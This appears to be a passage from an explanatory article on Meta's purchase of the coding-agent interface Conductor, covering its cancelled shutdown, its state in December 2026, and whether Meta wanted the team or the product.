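Axios reported the deal first, and Meta confirmed it to TechCrunch but declined to say more, according to Dina. Meta did not disclose the price, so it's unclear what return investors got on the $22 million they had put in seven months earlier. Holtz said the team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI division, and work with Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang. Friedman used to run GitHub, and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models.

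Ten people signed Conductor's announcement. In it, Holtz mentions "big, crazy plans for the next interface" and promises users something new in early 2027. He says only that people who liked Conductor will like it.

Other AI companies were also buying tools used alongside coding agents. In June OpenAI had announced that it would buy Ona, which provides cloud machines for agents to work on. On the day of the Conductor sale, it announced the purchase of Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and managing code. Conductor has used Pierre's library for displaying diffs since February 2026. OpenAI's purchase of Pierre probably matters little to Conductor, which has replaced its diff viewer once and could do so again.

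### The closing plan and its reversal

Under the plan of 4 November, Conductor immediately stopped accepting new users. Conductor Cloud, the hosted version, would become read-only on 13 November and close on 20 November. The Mac app would get new models and critical bug fixes until early 2027 and then wind down.

That left cloud users nine days before they could no longer send messages to their agents, and sixteen before the company would start deleting their data. The new product was at least another six weeks away. Conductor promised refunds to subscribers and added a command that moved a cloud workspace and its chats to the Mac. The online shop's developer could have used it to save the gift-card branch and the discussion of why the card numbers have twelve digits. But colleagues would no longer have been able to join the chat, and the agents would have gone back to sharing one Mac.

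Holtz cancelled the shutdown on 12 November, the day before the cloud service was due to become read-only. The company then added to its earlier release notes: "Conductor isn't shutting down. Conductor is back." Releasebot's *Conductor Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the notes last updated on 11 November, lists the closing dates but not the correction, which fits this timing.

The company seems to have decided quite suddenly to cancel the shutdown. On 9 November it was still fixing the app's shutdown banner, which linked to the wrong page. Version 0.94.2, a small update released soon afterwards, removed the banner from cloud workspaces.

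Anyone looking up Conductor could still easily think it is shutting down. Its release notes still list the old closing dates just above the correction, and Dina's article came out six days before the shutdown was cancelled.

Conductor doesn't give a reason in the notes. The company may have changed its mind because users complained, Meta decided the existing app was worth keeping, or the new product was going to take longer than expected. Complaints seem the most likely cause, since paying teams had just learned that they had nine days to move their work. A delay to the new product is less likely to have been discovered within eight days of the sale. But the timing is the only evidence for this, and more than one reason could be true.

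### Conductor in early December 2026

The heading above the release notes was still "Conductor is joining Meta" on 24 November, but by 3 December it had changed to "Building Conductor at Meta". Cancelling the shutdown didn't resolve everything that the closing plan had changed.

| | Plan of 4 November | Late November and early December |
|---|---|---|
| New users | No sign-ups or downloads | The home page has a "Get Conductor" button |
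| Conductor Cloud | Closes on 20 November | The home page still advertises it, and the shutdown banner is gone |
| Mac app | Winds down in early 2027 | No closing date |
| Payment | Refunds for subscribers, and Pro features free for existing Pro users | Unclear whether charges have resumed |
| User data | Cloud data deleted from 20 November, the rest in early 2027 | No general deletion date |
| Other companies' agents | New models until early 2027 | The home page lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's agent and OpenCode |

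Sign-ups have probably reopened. On 25 November, Conductor's home page invited visitors to get the app and try it. That alone doesn't prove that new accounts work or that new users can buy every plan.

Prices are less certain. The shutdown plan let existing Pro users keep their features for free, and it's unclear whether or when this will end. A team thinking of moving its agents to the cloud may want to check the current price first.

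When the sale was announced, the company said it had "never sold or trained on Conductor user data" and promised that it still wouldn't. That promise was part of the plan to close the service, which would also have deleted all user data by early 2027. Now that the service is continuing, Conductor has a reason to keep the data, and the promise has to hold for much longer. Nothing suggests that Meta has broken it, but users with sensitive code would be wise to check the current privacy policy instead of relying on the sale announcement.

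The change of owner matters most to people who work for Meta's competitors, such as the Google and Amazon engineers who Conductor says use the app. Conductor stores the chats from any cloud workspaces they use, but not from local ones. Now that Meta owns Conductor, an employer that had no objection to the app in October could reasonably object in December.

The sale didn't immediately interrupt Conductor's support for rival agents. The release that announced the sale also added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed five days later. But both additions came in the first week, when the company still planned to close, so they don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to supply a Meta product for years. OpenAI broke with Cursor after SpaceX bought it, and Conductor could lose access to models in the same way.

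Releases have also slowed. By 3 December, Conductor had gone 24 days without listing a new version, apart from small updates to the one from 9 November. The longest gap between entries from early September to 9 November was 13 days. The staff may have been busy changing employers, but if the gap continues into the new year, it will be a sign that they are spending most of their time on something else.

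### What Meta had before the purchase

Meta had released its first coding agent, Muse Code, on 5 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent*, 2026). It is a terminal program that runs on the Muse Spark 1.2 model (Campbell, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*, 2026).

Muse Code can divide a task among several subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts and directs. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches Muse Code coding agent*, describes them as persistent, which presumably means they keep running or keep their context after one small job. Meta says the subagents solve hard problems faster and more accurately, with less need for a person to step in.

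This only partly overlaps with what Conductor does. If the shop's developer asks Muse Code to build gift cards, one subagent could write the database code while another changes the checkout page. The developer would still need somewhere to follow separate tasks like the tax fix and the search box, compare the diffs and decide what to merge. Conductor handles that much better than a terminal program like Muse Code.

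Few programmers seem to have taken up Muse Code in its first two months. Amplifying's *Muse Code* (2026) counts public work on GitHub that carries an agent's name. By 12 October it had found 568 items for Muse Code, which ranked 29th among all the agents tracked and 25th among the 40 that run from the command line. Actual use must be higher, because the count leaves out private code and work that doesn't name the agent. Other agents' work is also partly hidden, so the ranking is more informative than the total, though some agents may add their names more often than others.

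Dina notes that Meta's general assistant, Muse, has more than 10 million users. Most of them presumably aren't programmers, so they don't give Muse Code an easy way to reach developers.

### Whether Meta bought a team or a product

Meta may have bought Conductor mainly to hire its team. Meta had a new coding agent with few visible users, and Holtz's team had spent more than a year building an interface for that kind of program. Or Meta may have wanted the app itself and the developers who use it. Dina, citing Axios, says the Conductor and Pierre deals both target developers, whom Axios called AI's most important power users. This explains Meta's interest but fits either motive, since Meta could reach developers through an existing app or hire people to build a new one.

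The closing plan is the best evidence that Meta mainly wanted the team. A company that buys a product to gain its users doesn't normally stop new downloads on the first day. Keeping the download available would have cost almost nothing. The plan would also have pushed paying teams out of the cloud service weeks before a replacement was available, and many would have moved to a competitor and stayed there.

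The refunds are weaker evidence, because Meta could easily give up the subscription revenue and still want the subscribers as users. Even 10,000 Pro subscribers, a hypothetical number, would bring in only $6 million a year.

Conductor promised to keep adding new models to the Mac app until early 2027, when the new product was due. That doesn't fit a simple hiring deal, because a buyer that wanted only the staff could have frozen the app immediately. Meta may therefore have wanted to keep the Mac users and move them to the new product, and may have considered the cloud service too expensive or troublesome to keep for two more months.

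The reversal makes it more likely that Meta values Conductor as a product. Maintaining the app takes substantial work because the agents it runs change constantly, and three releases between late September and mid-October each fixed dozens of bugs. That work leaves the engineers less time for whatever Meta hired the team to build, so if Meta had cared only about the new project, it would have had good reason to let the shutdown go ahead.

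Meta could also have kept Conductor running to avoid annoying the developers it hopes to win over. That would cost little if the team did little more than update the agents and fix serious bugs, and the slow pace of releases since 9 November is consistent with this. The website heading "Building Conductor at Meta" is only weak evidence of more ambitious plans.

Muse Code gives Meta a reason to want Conductor's users as well. Conductor claims that more than 100,000 builders use it. If 1% of them used Muse Code for one public change that carried its name, Amplifying's count would rise by 1,000, nearly twice as many as it had found by October. Meta wouldn't have to persuade these people to try a coding agent, because they already use one every day.

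There is a limit to how hard Meta can push Conductor's users toward Muse Code. On 25 November, Conductor's home page didn't list Muse Code among the agents. Making it the default for new users would get more people to try it, but also making Claude or Codex harder to use would damage Conductor's main advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's own apps. Many of the users Meta wants to reach could then leave for those apps or for Paseo.

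Meta probably bought Conductor mainly for its team, then decided that the app was worth more than it had first assumed. It is hard to explain the ban on new users if Meta mainly wanted the product, or the cancelled shutdown if the app was worth nothing to it. Meta did not disclose the price. Knowing it might help a little, but AI companies pay so much for skilled people that even a high price wouldn't prove that Meta wanted the product.

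The product promised for early 2027 should be more revealing. If it is a new version of Conductor that still runs Claude Code and Codex, the existing app and its users were probably important to Meta. If it is a separate app built around Muse Code, and Conductor gets only occasional fixes, then the reversal mostly postponed Conductor's end. Developers can use the Mac app without knowing which it will be, because their work is in ordinary Git branches that they can open elsewhere. The risk is greater for a team about to spend a week setting up Conductor Cloud.
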